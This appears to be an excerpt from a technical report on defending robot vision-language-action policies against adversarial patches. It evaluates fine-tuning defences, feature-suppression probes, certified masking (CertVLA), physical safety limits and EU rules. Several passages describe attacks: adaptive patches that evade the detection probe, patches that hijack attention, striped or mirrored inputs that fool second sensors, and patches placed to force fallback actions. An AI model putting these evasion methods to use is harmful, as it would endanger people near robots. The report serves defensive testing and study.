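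The defence has a clear drawback on long tasks. Without a patch, success fell from 50% to 30%, but this could be chance, since it is a change from 10 successes to 6 in 20 rollouts. However, success also fell by 25 points with each control patch, and those figures come from 60 rollouts each. The edited regions barely overlapped the shuffled patch, so the method was probably erasing things the robot needed.

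Two of the other results are less impressive than they appear. Zhu and colleagues report that the defended robot succeeded at least once on 95% of tasks under UADA. Each task had six rollouts, so a robot that succeeded in only 40% of its rollouts on each task would be expected to reach the same figure. On another policy, NORA, the defence raised success under attack only from 37.1% to 40.1%, a difference that chance could explain.

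The average decision took 549 milliseconds with the defence and 265 without it. An ordinary step took 263 milliseconds, but a full search took 5.9 seconds, during which a real arm would have to stop or keep following an old command. A patch that appears just after a search could stay untreated for 19 steps, or about five seconds, before the next one. Wu and colleagues found that two seconds under a patch made most long tasks unrecoverable. Searching at every step does not solve this, because success fell to 4.2% when Zhu and colleagues did that and kept no edits from one step to the next.

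The defence was tested only against patches made in advance, not against adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack could place a patch near the gripper, where the defence discounts attention. Tae and Lee's strongest patches covered exactly that area in the wrist camera's view. Another adaptive attack could limit how much attention the patch draws while still changing the robot's actions. Both would be reasonable additions to a release test of this defence.

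### Fine-tuning on attacked images

A robot's maker can retrain the policy to give the right action despite the patch, instead of cleaning up images while the robot works. Xu and colleagues proposed such a defence along with their EDPA attack. They retrain only the image encoder and leave the language backbone and action output unchanged.

Training alternates between improving a patch and teaching the encoder to resist it. The encoder sees every intermediate version of the patch, and every 1,000 rounds the patch starts again from random colours, so that the encoder doesn't just learn one pattern. It minimises

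$$\tfrac12\,\|E(x)-E_0(x)\|^2+\tfrac12\,\|E(x^{+})-E_0(x)\|^2$$

where $E_0$ is the original encoder, $E$ the new one, $x$ a clean image and $x^{+}$ the same image with a patch. The first term preserves the encoder's normal output, and the second pulls its output for the patched image towards what the original encoder gave for the clean one.

Retraining the encoder cut OpenVLA's average failure rate under the EDPA attack from 100% to 65.8%, but raised its failure rate without a patch by about 1.5 points. Under UADA, an attack not used in the retraining, the policy still failed 78.3% of the time. On LIBERO-Long it failed over 90% of the time under either attack. Retraining did make the policy much less sensitive to random patches, and it failed hardly more often with one than without.

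Xu and colleagues' main results do not include tests with a patch re-optimised on the new encoder. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested the same defence with their own attack, AGSD, and the defence failed 96.6% of the time. A company that relied on the original result would have badly overestimated its protection.

### Protecting the policy's attention

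Zhang and colleagues' attack draws the policy's attention to the patch. Their defence, SARF, therefore trains the encoder to keep attention where it would be without the patch. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, processes the clean image, while the model in training, the student, processes a disturbed one. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}$$

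The first term keeps the student's image features pointing in the same direction as the teacher's. The second compares how the two models spread their attention over the image when choosing an action. The third keeps the similarities between image tiles the same, with most weight on the tiles relevant to the instruction. On LIBERO-Spatial, removing the attention term raised the failure rate under AGSD from 17.0% to 87.5%. Removing the feature term raised the failure rate without any patch from 14.4% to 31.6%.

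The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates as Zhang and colleagues report them, averaged over the four suites.

| Patch | No defence | Xu and colleagues' defence | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| Random | 49.5% | 27.2% | 24.6% |
| UADA | 97.3% | 78.3% | 26.8% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% | 27.4% |
| AGSD | 100% | 96.6% | 28.6% |

Zhang and colleagues evidently copied the first four results for Xu and colleagues' defence from the original paper rather than replicating them, since the averages match to the first decimal place in every suite.

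SARF's 28.6% comes from an adaptive attack, in which the group optimised a new AGSD patch on the defended model. Few defences of robot policies have been tested even this far. But the new patch caused only four percentage points more failures than a random one, which could mean either that the defence is very good or that the attack was poor. The attack tried to capture the model's attention, which is what the defence protects. An attacker could instead use the defended model's weights to optimise a patch directly for action errors, which is UADA's objective. Zhang and colleagues don't report re-optimising their UADA or EDPA patches, and they list adaptive attacks by other groups as future work.

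They also tested a real PiPER arm on three tasks, with 100 trials of each task in each condition. Success fell from 72% without a patch to 23% with a printed one. SARF raised it to 65%, and Xu and colleagues' defence raised it to 40.7%. The printed patch was the same for every version of the policy, so the real-world test was not adaptive. The results also omit success rates for the defended arm without a patch and for any version with a control patch.

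*VLAGuard*, by two of the same researchers, reports similar results for a closely related defence. OpenVLA's failure rate in LIBERO fell from 100% to 25.9%. In 2,000 real-world trials, some with the defence and some without, it raised average success under attack from 23.0% to 67.4%.

The two papers are probably not independent evidence. They share two researchers and report the same results for the undefended policy under attack: a 100% failure rate in simulation and 23.0% success on the real robot. The fall to 25.9% is plausible for the patches the researchers tried, but a replication by another group would add more confidence than their second paper does.

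Fine-tuning adds no delay once the robot is running. But it produces a new policy, so the maker has to repeat both the ordinary performance tests and the patch tests, including on tasks that were not part of the fine-tuning.

### Suppressing a feature when an alarm goes off

Horiba and colleagues alter the policy's internal numbers while it runs, without changing its weights. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites those numbers as a mixture of a few features from a large set. They then switch a UADA patch on and off during rollouts and look for the feature whose value most closely tracks whether the patch is on.

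A second component, the probe, is a weighted sum of the policy's internal numbers that raises an alarm when it detects a patch. After an alarm, the method changes each internal state $h$ to

$$\tilde h=h-\lambda\,z\,d$$

where $z$ is how active the feature is, $d$ is its direction and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to remove. Without an alarm, nothing changes.

The probe detected the patch in 82% to 85% of the moments when it was in view and raised false alarms in under 1% of the others. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Long, each measured over 500 rollouts.

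| Policy | Patch appearances per rollout | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0 | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 3 | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 10 | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 41.4% | 36.6% |
| SmolVLA | 3 | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| SmolVLA | 10 | 6.2% | 7.6% |

Only the gain from 26.0% to 32.4% is too large for chance to explain easily. A better alarm would probably not help much either. When the experimenters gave the method the exact times when the patch was present, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached only 29.2% with ten appearances. Leaving the suppression on all the time cut the model's success rate without a patch to 35.2%, so the suppressed feature evidently also contributes to normal performance.

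The main advantage of the probe and the suppression is that they need very little computation. But the patches appeared only intermittently, and the main experiments include no adaptive attack. An attacker with the weights could add the probe's score to the objective and look for a patch that doesn't trigger it. In the same group's experiments, the plain picture of a gripper did more harm than the optimised patch. A tester should also try that picture, because a probe trained on UADA patches may not recognise it.

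### Limits on speed and force

The defences described so far all try to make the policy choose the right action. Other safeguards limit the arm's movement whatever the policy chooses. As in the supervised trials, these safeguards need a controller that the policy cannot override. A software update can remove a speed cap that is in the same program as the policy.

A safety-rated function is one whose designers have shown, to a stated level of reliability, that a failed part will not silently remove the protection. A safety-rated speed limit, for example, may measure each joint twice and stop the arm if the two readings disagree. An adversarial patch can't change those readings because they don't come from a camera.

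Limiting speed reduces the energy of an impact, which grows with the square of the speed. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms has 5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and about 0.3 joules at 0.25 metres per second. The limit does not stop the arm from going to the wrong place or from slowly pressing someone's hand against the table.

A force limit restricts how hard the robot can press. The controller compares the effort in the joints with what the movement should need, and stops the robot or backs it away if the difference is too large. The robot still needs a speed limit to keep the first impact mild, because the controller can react only after contact has begun. A force limit also depends on the contact surface being blunt. A force of 100 newtons gives a pressure of 1 megapascal over a square centimetre, but 100 megapascals over a square millimetre of blade. A limit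 that makes an empty gripper safe may therefore be useless when the gripper holds a knife, and a picking arm that handles returned goods could well pick one up.

Neither limit prevents a dropped object from hurting someone. However slowly the arm moves, a one-kilogram tin that falls one metre lands with almost 10 joules, twice the energy of the 10-kilogram arm at full speed. A gripper that stays closed when it loses power would help, as would an interlock that lets the gripper open only when the joint readings place it over the table or a bin. The arm could still drop an item into the wrong bin, but a barcode scan or a scale at each bin could detect the error afterwards.

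### Stops, sensors and fences

A protective stop halts the arm when a separate sensor detects a person nearby. The sensor might be a light curtain, a pressure mat or a laser scanner, none of which uses the policy's cameras. The stop has to begin while the person is still far enough away. If someone walks towards the arm at speed $v_p$ while the arm moves towards them at $v_r$, the distance needed is about

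$$S=v_p(t_r+t_b)+v_r t_r+\tfrac12 v_r t_b$$

where $t_r$ is the time the system takes to react and $t_b$ is the time the arm takes to brake. Take a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and an arm that brakes from 1 metre per second in 0.3 seconds. The distance is 89 centimetres. At 25 centimetres per second, with the same braking strength, it is 31. A real installation needs a further margin for sensor errors and for an arm reaching past the edge of the detection area.

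The stop prevents most collisions with people who walk up to the robot. It does little for someone whose hand is already in the gripper, and that person needs a way to open the gripper without power. A stopped arm may also hold a heavy item over the table. The patch may still be there after the person leaves, so the robot should restart only after someone has checked the workspace.

These stops can also make the robot easy to disable, because anyone who can step onto the mat can halt the work, with or without a patch. Most companies can accept this in return for fewer injuries, but it is a poor tradeoff where stopping is itself dangerous, as with a drone in flight or a robot supporting a patient.

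A restricted workspace keeps the arm away from people. Physical fences and mechanical stops are the most reliable way to do this, but a safety controller can also enforce a boundary by calculating where the arm is from its joint positions. These limits protect people outside the arm's reach from the arm itself, but not from objects it throws. An object released one metre above the floor lands about 45 centimetres away if it is moving at 1 metre per second, and about 11 centimetres away at 25 centimetres per second. The boundary therefore needs either extra room for the arm's load or a solid screen.

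Testers can check all of these safeguards without making a patch by replacing the policy with a program that sends the most dangerous commands available, such as full speed towards the boundary, a steady push just below the force limit, or opening the gripper at the highest point. If the safeguards hold, no patch can cause a worse result through those commands. The test should also run all the safeguards together, because they can interfere with one another, as those in OpenPilot did.

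### Keeping patches out of view

An attacker needs a place to put the patch. For the picking arm, a barrier that keeps visitors an arm's length from the table would prevent most of them from leaving a sheet on it. Staff could also put each item on a plain tray and clear the tray between picks, so that a sheet couldn't stay under the items for hours. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a sheet did the most damage in that position.

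The maker can also blank out the parts of the overhead image that the task never uses. Because the overhead camera is fixed, a single mask can remove posters, passing shirts and the floor from the policy's input. The same mask would not work for the wrist camera, which moves. A policy trained on full images may do worse on masked ones, so it needs training, or at least testing, with the mask in place.

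None of this stops a sender from putting a patch on a parcel. The sender chooses what to print on it, and the robot has to see the parcel to pick it up. Once the company has controlled access to the table, patches on labels and packaging become the most important ones to test.

### Whether a second sensor is independent

A second sensor adds the most protection when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a camera misses a person 10% of the time and a laser scanner misses them 1% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both sensors miss the person 0.1% of the time. But an attacker will look for a cause that defeats both. If half of the scanner's misses have a cause that always defeats the camera too, both sensors miss the person 0.55% of the time, more than five times as often.

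Stereo cameras are a tempting second sensor, because they measure distance rather than recognise objects. They find the same point in two images taken side by side and calculate its distance from how far the point has shifted. Stripes confuse this calculation, because one stripe looks like the next. For a flat striped surface facing the cameras, matching each stripe to its neighbour gives a false distance of

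$$Z'=Z\,\frac{B}{B\pm w}$$

where $Z$ is the true distance, $B$ is the gap between the two cameras and $w$ is the spacing of the stripes. With cameras 12 centimetres apart and stripes repeating every 3 centimetres, a surface 4 metres away can appear to be at 3.2 metres or at 5.3.

University of Florida researchers tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and found this weakness in all of them. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it appeared close enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place can cause this error, and so can ordinary objects such as fences.

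A colour camera and a stereo camera that look at the same table are not independent, because someone could print stripes beside an optimised patch and disrupt both with a single sheet. A tester should measure distance errors in both directions, since an object that seems too near causes a needless stop, but one that seems too far away could let the arm come too close to a person. The researchers developed fixes for both kinds of system and tested them in simulation and on a real vehicle. The university's announcement gives no success rates for the fixes and mentions no adaptive attack.

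Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Although it works differently from a camera, both can be vulnerable at the lens. The tape attack that Laskov describes works on both types of sensor, but the attacker has to touch each one to defeat both. A group from Munich presented the attack at the VehicleSec symposium in August 2026 under the name "perspective-shift attack".

A check for a blocked camera might miss such tape because, judging by the attack's name, the sensor may still produce a plausible view with objects in the wrong place. A better check for the picking arm would be to fix a target at a known position and confirm at the start of each shift that every sensor locates it there. Inspecting the lenses is still worthwhile, but mounting the sensors out of reach is better.

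Some attacks on a second sensor need no contact. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes a mirror that reflects a vehicle's lidar beams back at it. The lidar treats the whole path as a straight line, so a mirror 5 metres ahead makes a copy of the vehicle appear 10 metres ahead, and the vehicle brakes for it. Polished metal in a warehouse might cause similar errors by accident. Thermal cameras can also be attacked. In driving tests reported in *The Heat Is On*, attacks made them miss pedestrians up to 100% of the time and created false obstacles with a 91% success rate. The false obstacles lasted for minutes after the attack ended.

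What an attacker has to do also depends on how the robot combines its sensor readings. In sensor fusion, one program merges the readings into a single picture of the scene. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that fusion filters out simple false lidar readings, because the camera shows nothing in the same place. Fusion gives much less protection when the attacker keeps the two sensors consistent. Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a study in which two small objects hid a vehicle from camera, lidar and radar at the same time.

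Either sensor should be able to trigger a protective stop on its own, so that an attacker who wants to hide a person has to fool both. This causes more false stops, because fooling one sensor is enough to stop the robot. The person-detecting sensor should also have its own power supply, mounting and processor, because the failure of a shared part can disable both sensors even without an attack.

Testers can measure whether two sensors fail independently by recording both in tests with adversarial patches, stripes, mirrors and taped lenses, and counting how often both miss a dummy at the same moment. If the rate of joint misses is much higher than the product of the two separate miss rates, the second sensor provides less protection than its own reliability suggests.

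### Choosing among the measures

The first purchases for the picking arm should be the speed and force limits, a presence sensor with a protective stop, and the gripper interlock. They protect people even from a patch that nobody tested. Fine-tuning can then reduce the number of failed picks. The table gives the main reasons for each measure.

| Measure | Choose it when | Cost and delay | What it leaves | Adaptive attack tried, or test needed |
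|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image preprocessing | A small gain is worth having at almost no cost | Almost no delay; may remove useful detail | Most patches tried by Wang and colleagues | Yes, for JPEG compression: it helped, but far less than against ordinary patches |
| Patch removal (RECLAIM) | Retraining is impossible and the robot can safely pause | Pauses of 5.9 seconds; more failures on long tasks | About half of attacked rollouts still fail | No |
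| Fine-tuning on attacked images (Xu and colleagues) | Random clutter is the main concern | Retraining; no added delay | Most optimised patches | Not in the original study; a later attack caused 96.6% failures |
| Attention-protecting fine-tuning (SARF, VLAGuard) | The maker can retrain and repeat its tests | Retraining; no added delay | Possibly attacks that do not target attention | Yes for SARF, with one objective in simulation |
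| Feature suppression | For research; the gains are too small to rely on | Little delay; possible loss of normal success | Most of the damage | No |
| Speed and force limits | People can come within reach | Slower work | Wrong movements, sharp tools, dropped objects | Send worst-case commands |
| Presence sensor and protective stop | People approach from outside the work area | Floor space and false stops | Trapped hands, suspended loads, deliberate stoppages | Walk a dummy in from every side, with the sensor under attack |
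| Fence or restricted workspace | People do not need to share the space | Floor space; slower access | Thrown objects, damage inside the fence | Drive the arm at the boundary with a load |
| Gripper interlock and checks at the bins | A dropped or misplaced item matters | An extra scan or weighing for each item | Breakage; items the gripper loses by accident | Command the gripper to open everywhere |
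| Control over objects in view | Outsiders can reach the workspace | Barriers, trays and staff time | Patches on the goods themselves | Ask someone to try to leave a sheet there |

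## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A defence that survives one adaptive attack may fail against the next. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every patch up to a stated size. Most certified defences for camera images hide parts of the picture.

A program can paint a grey square, called a mask, over part of an image. If the mask covers the whole patch, the patch's content can't affect the model's output. The program doesn't know where the patch is, so it tries many masks, arranged so that at least one covers the patch wherever it lies. The hard part is working out which masked images are free of the patch, because the attacker can influence the model's output on the others.

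### Image labels

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solved this for image classifiers by adding a second mask. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch up to $p$ pixels wide and $k$ masks along each side, they use

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

where $s$ is the distance from the start of one mask to the start of the next, and $m$ is the width of each mask. Neighbouring masks overlap by $p-1$ pixels, so a patch that sticks out past the end of one lies wholly inside the next. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, six masks per side have to be 64 pixels wide. That makes 36 masks, each hiding 8% of the image.

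The procedure has three steps:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second one. If the label never changes, output it.
3. If no label passes that test, output the majority label.

The proof needs one condition, called two-mask correctness, which means that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The labels in step 1 then can't all be the same wrong label, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right one. A wrong label can't pass step 2, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right label. If the majority label is wrong, the right label is in the minority and passes step 2, so the procedure never reaches step 3.

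A tester can check this condition on labelled photographs without making any patches. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best classifier with the defence labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same type of model without it. For a square patch covering 2% of the picture, the condition held for 62.1% of images, so an attacker limited to one such patch cannot push accuracy on the test photographs below that figure.

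Fewer images can be certified when the attacker has more freedom over the shape or number of patches. Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% of 500 sampled images against one square patch covering 1% of the image, 49.8% against any rectangle of that area, and 45.8% against two 1% squares.

The classifier must also work on images partly covered by large grey squares. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images with two normally trained classifiers. Training the classifiers on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. Without that training, accuracy against real patches was slightly lower with the defence than with no defence.

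### Why robot actions need a different test

Two labels either match or differ, but two masked images will rarely produce exactly the same seven numbers for an arm, even without a patch. A test that requires identical outputs would therefore almost never pass. The normal amount of disagreement also depends on what the masks hide. Covering the bowl may change the movement much more than covering an empty corner of the table.

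PatchCleanser's proof also concerns a single image, whereas a robot operates in closed loop.

### How CertVLA works

CertVLA, introduced in August 2026, extends the method to VLAs. It keeps PatchCleanser's covering condition: with masks $M$ pixels wide that start $s$ pixels apart, the patch can be at most $M-s+1$ pixels wide. It replaces the comparison of labels with a normalised distance between actions:

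$$z_{ij}=\frac{d(A_i,A_{ij})}{Q_{ij}+\epsilon}$$

$A_i$ is the chunk of actions the policy outputs under mask $i$, $A_{ij}$ is its output when mask $j$ is added, and $d$ is the distance between the two. $Q_{ij}$ is the normal distance between the two outputs without an attack. In the main experiments, it is set at the 95th percentile. The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Mask $i$ passes if $z_{ij}$ is at most a threshold $\tau$ for every second mask $j$. The robot then carries out $A_i$, the action the policy computed with only mask $i$ applied. If no mask passes, the robot uses a fallback action that has no certificate.

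To set the threshold, CertVLA gives each clean episode a single score:

$$S=\max_t\,\min_i\,\max_j\; z_{t,i,j}$$

The inner maximum is the worst disagreement for mask $i$ at query $t$, where a query is one call to the policy for a new chunk. The minimum is the smallest of these worst disagreements across the masks, and the outer maximum is the largest such minimum over all queries in the episode. An episode therefore scores $\tau$ or less exactly when, at every query, at least one mask has a worst disagreement of $\tau$ or less.

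The threshold comes from conformal calibration, which uses a sample of scores to give a guarantee about the next one. In its standard form, the tester runs $n$ clean episodes and takes the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score as $\tau$. A new clean episode from the same conditions then has at least a $1-\alpha$ chance of passing. With 99 episodes and $\alpha=0.5$, $\tau$ is the 50th smallest score.

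CertVLA's main experiments use $\alpha=0.5$, which guarantees acceptance of only half of clean episodes. Lowering $\alpha$ would increase the number accepted, but it would also raise $\tau$ and let a patch push the robot's actions further.

A whole rollout gets a certificate only if every query passes.

### What the proof says

If a rollout is certified, then at every query the executed chunk $\tilde A_t$ satisfies

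$$d\big(\tilde A_t,\;A^{\text{clean}}_{t,i,j^\star}\big)\;\le\;\tau\,(Q_{ij^\star}+\epsilon)$$

where $A^{\text{clean}}_{t,i,j^\star}$ is what the policy would output from the same position, under the same two masks, if there were no patch. The reason is short. One of the second masks, $j^\star$, covers the patch, so the patch can't affect that prediction, and the executed chunk has already passed a comparison with it. The patch may move between queries, and its content makes no difference.

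This proves that the robot's actions are consistent with patch-free predictions, but not that the robot completes its task, because a prediction made with two grey squares over the scene may be wrong even without a patch. Small permitted differences can also add up. Suppose the normal disagreement is half a centimetre per chunk and $\tau$ is 2. A patch could then shift the hand by up to a centimetre per chunk, or 20 centimetres over 20 chunks if every shift went the same way. These numbers are invented, but Wu and colleagues found that patch errors tend to keep pointing in one direction. Later images may let the policy correct the drift, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

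To guarantee task success, CertVLA needs an extra condition called dual-mask rollout correctness. This requires that a defended rollout always finishes the task if each of its action chunks stays within a given distance of some prediction made from patch-free images with two masks applied. A tester can check the corresponding condition for a classifier by trying every pair of masks, but the robot condition covers an unlimited number of possible paths, so successful test rollouts can support it without proving it. Even if the condition holds, the robot could finish the task while moving unsafely.

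### Results in simulation

The table gives success rates on LIBERO, averaged over the four suites. A rollout counts as certified only if it succeeds and every query passes. Judging by the percentages, each suite appears to have had 100 rollouts, and the 95% intervals for patches are calculated from that number.

| Policy | Patch: defended | Patch: certified | Object texture: defended | Object texture: certified |
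|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned with two masks | 94.0% (91–96) | 82.5% (78–86) | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% (91–96) | 94.0% (91–96) | 78.0% | 76.75% |
| $\pi_0$ | 83.5% (79–87) | 61.75% (57–66) | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 90.75% (87–93) | 76.5% (72–80) | 94.5% | 88.5% |

CertVLA's certified rates come from rollouts with particular patches, so they are not guaranteed minimums like PatchCleanser's 62.1%, which holds for every allowed patch. A different patch could make more queries fail and lower CertVLA's certified rate without contradicting the proof.

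The main results also omit how the same policies perform without the defence. For OpenVLA-OFT, other work suggests a large benefit, because Lu and colleagues used a transferred patch to cut the success of its separately fine-tuned versions from 97% to 43.5%. For $\pi_0$, the benefit is uncertain. The same attack method left the undefended $\pi_0$ at 86%, higher than its 83.5% with CertVLA. CertVLA may have faced a stronger attack, but a comparison on identical rollouts would show whether it helps.

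OpenVLA's 94% under attack is far above the original model's 76.5% without a patch. The extra fine-tuning must have changed the policy considerably, so the fair baseline is the fine-tuned policy with neither a patch nor a defence.

The threshold may also be looser than $\alpha=0.5$ suggests. If the calibration and test episodes came from the same conditions and tied scores were rare, it should accept about half of clean episodes, but OpenVLA-OFT was certified in 94% of rollouts even with a patch in view. A looser threshold could result from calibration episodes that were harder than the test episodes, or from a calibration more cautious than the standard rule, so a tester should ask to see the calibration scores.

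Textured objects caused the most trouble on LIBERO-Long, where defended success fell to 37% for OpenVLA and 40% for OpenVLA-OFT.

### The trial on a real robot

CertVLA also tested $\pi_{0.5}$ in ten trials of a pick-and-place task, using one arm of a two-armed Piper robot, a fixed camera and a wrist camera.

| Condition | Successes out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9 | 60–98% |
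| Printed patch, no defence | 4 | 17–69% |
| Printed patch, CertVLA | 6 | 31–83% |
| Printed patch, CertVLA, certified | 3 | 11–60% |

The patch probably reduced success, although the trial had no control patch. The evidence that the defence helped is much weaker. The gain from four successes to six has an interval from about −21 to 53 percentage points, so the defence could have lowered the success rate. Reliably detecting a rise from 40% to 60% would take about 97 trials in each condition.

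### The computing cost

With $K$ masks, a query can need up to $K$ runs of the policy with one mask applied and $K^2$ with two. One of the grids in CertVLA's sensitivity tests has 64 masks, so a query can need up to 4,160 runs. In the best case, the first mask passes and the search stops after 65 runs, one with that mask alone and 64 with a second mask added.

In *TurboVLA*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2026) timed all four policies on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The last row uses the fastest version of $\pi_0$ from *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), timed on the same type of card with two camera views. The totals assume that the policy processes the masked images one after another.

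| Policy | One run | Best case (65 runs) | Worst case (4,160 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 112 ms | 7.3 s | 7.8 min |
| OpenVLA | 203 ms | 13.2 s | 14.1 min |
| $\pi_0$ | 219 ms | 14.2 s | 15.2 min |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 239 ms | 15.5 s | 16.6 min |
| $\pi_0$, optimised for speed | 27 ms | 1.8 s | 1.9 min |

The controller in *CT-VAM* (2026) is meant to perform 20 actions per second on a real robot. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which introduced OpenVLA-OFT, uses chunks of eight actions, which last 0.4 seconds at that rate. The best case takes 18 times as long, and the worst case takes over 1,100 times as long. The simulated success rates may not reflect any harm from this delay, because a simulator can pause.

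Two masks hide the same pixels in either order, so applying 64 masks in pairs gives only 2,080 different images. Several graphics cards can also share the work, and longer chunks of actions leave more time for it. A chunk of 63 actions lasts 3.2 seconds, long enough for the 1.8-second best case, but by the end of it the robot would be acting on an image about five seconds old, which is risky near people.

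Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask hides more of the image. For a 38-pixel patch, 16 masks need at most 272 runs, but each mask has to be 84 pixels wide and hides 14% of the image. With 64 masks, each hides about 7%. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) certifies image labels with a single round of masks, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks. A similar method for actions would need a new proof, and 64 runs of OpenVLA-OFT would still take seven seconds.

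### How large a patch the certificate allows

Some of CertVLA's sensitivity tests use a patch limit of 38 pixels. By the earlier formula for patch size, a square patch facing a 224-pixel camera with a 60-degree view has a width in pixels of

$$w\approx 194\,\frac{L}{d}$$

where $L$ is the width of the patch and $d$ its distance from the camera. A 10-centimetre patch spans about 19 pixels at one metre and passes the 38-pixel limit at about half a metre. Turned by 45 degrees, it passes the limit at 72 centimetres, because its corners stick out further.

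Both main threats to the picking arm exceed this limit. A 26-centimetre sheet on the table spans 50 pixels in the overhead view, and a 10-centimetre parcel label spans 65 pixels when the wrist camera is 30 centimetres away. Larger masks could cover the label, but in a set of 64, each would be 84 pixels wide, or 13 centimetres at that distance. The mask that covers the label may then also hide the item the arm is trying to pick up, which would make the patch-free prediction of little use.

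Patches in published attacks also tend to be larger than 38 pixels. Wang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, whose attacks CertVLA cites, both use patches that cover 5% of the image by default, which is 50 pixels across. When Lu and colleagues transferred patches optimised on real images to OpenVLA-OFT, the model's success rate in simulated rollouts fell from 79.75% with a 39-pixel patch to 61.5% with the default size and 20.75% with a patch about 71 pixels wide. A tester should therefore check which patch size a certified success rate applies to.

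### Checks before relying on a certificate

A short program can check the covering condition exhaustively. A 38-pixel square has 34,969 possible positions in a 224-pixel image, and the program confirms that some mask covers each one. Choosing the right limit on patch size is harder. The tester should place the largest plausible sheet in the workspace, run the robot through its normal work and record the sheet's greatest width and height in every camera. If one sheet can appear in two views, or an attacker can leave two sheets, the masks have to cover every combination of positions.

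The proof also assumes that the patch changes only the pixels where it appears. A bright patch can break this assumption by altering the camera's exposure, and a glossy one by casting a reflection elsewhere on the table. No single mask removes either effect. Locking the camera's exposure and colour balance would help, and comparing photographs with and without the patch would show whether pixels outside it change.

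The tester should convert $\tau$ into centimetres and degrees of movement for each pair of masks, then work out where the largest permitted errors could take the arm over a whole task. The calibration episodes need to come from the site where the robot will work, and the tester should repeat the calibration after any change to the policy, cameras or lighting. The tester must measure success without a patch while the defence is switched on, at the speed of the computer that will ship with the robot.

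The fallback needs its own test because an attacker may try to trigger it. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, poisoned 1% of a model's training data and cut the share of predictions it could certify by up to 95 percentage points. An attacker with a patch may not need access to the training data, because they could put the patch where the only masks that cover it also hide the bowl, and those masks may then fail the consistency check. If the robot keeps moving after a failed check, the certificate no longer limits what the patch can do. If the robot stops, the attacker can halt the work, though near people that is usually less harmful than letting it continue. The tester should optimise some patches to cause failed checks and record how often they succeed.

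## Legal requirements, standards and the decision to deploy

As of December 2026, none of the main laws and standards for robot makers sets a minimum score for robots tested against adversarial patches. A few mention this kind of attack, while others only require the maker to consider deliberate interference. The maker therefore has to argue that the robot is safe enough for a stated use, and someone has to judge that argument.

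### European law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to naming patches. Under its robustness rules, published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, makers of AI systems classed as high-risk must take measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum level of robustness. Makers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not how far an attack lowers it.

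Article 9 of the same Act requires makers covered by these rules to test before sale, against metrics and thresholds that they have chosen in advance. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide, lists reports of tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions" among the records that would show compliance. A test in dim light would fit that description even if it included no adversarial patch.

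More detail should come from harmonised standards. A product that meets these European technical standards is legally presumed to comply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and aims partly to inform those standards and the methods of measurement.

For most robots, Article 15 no longer applies directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few general provisions apply. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on testing, robustness, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Surgical robots are medical devices, which the amendment did not move, so Article 15 will apply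 directly to high-risk ones from 2 August 2028.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly performs safety functions in machines and its failure can kill. The amendment's stated aim is to avoid overlapping rules while keeping the same level of protection. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission must also ask for unified standards that satisfy both the AI Act and product law.

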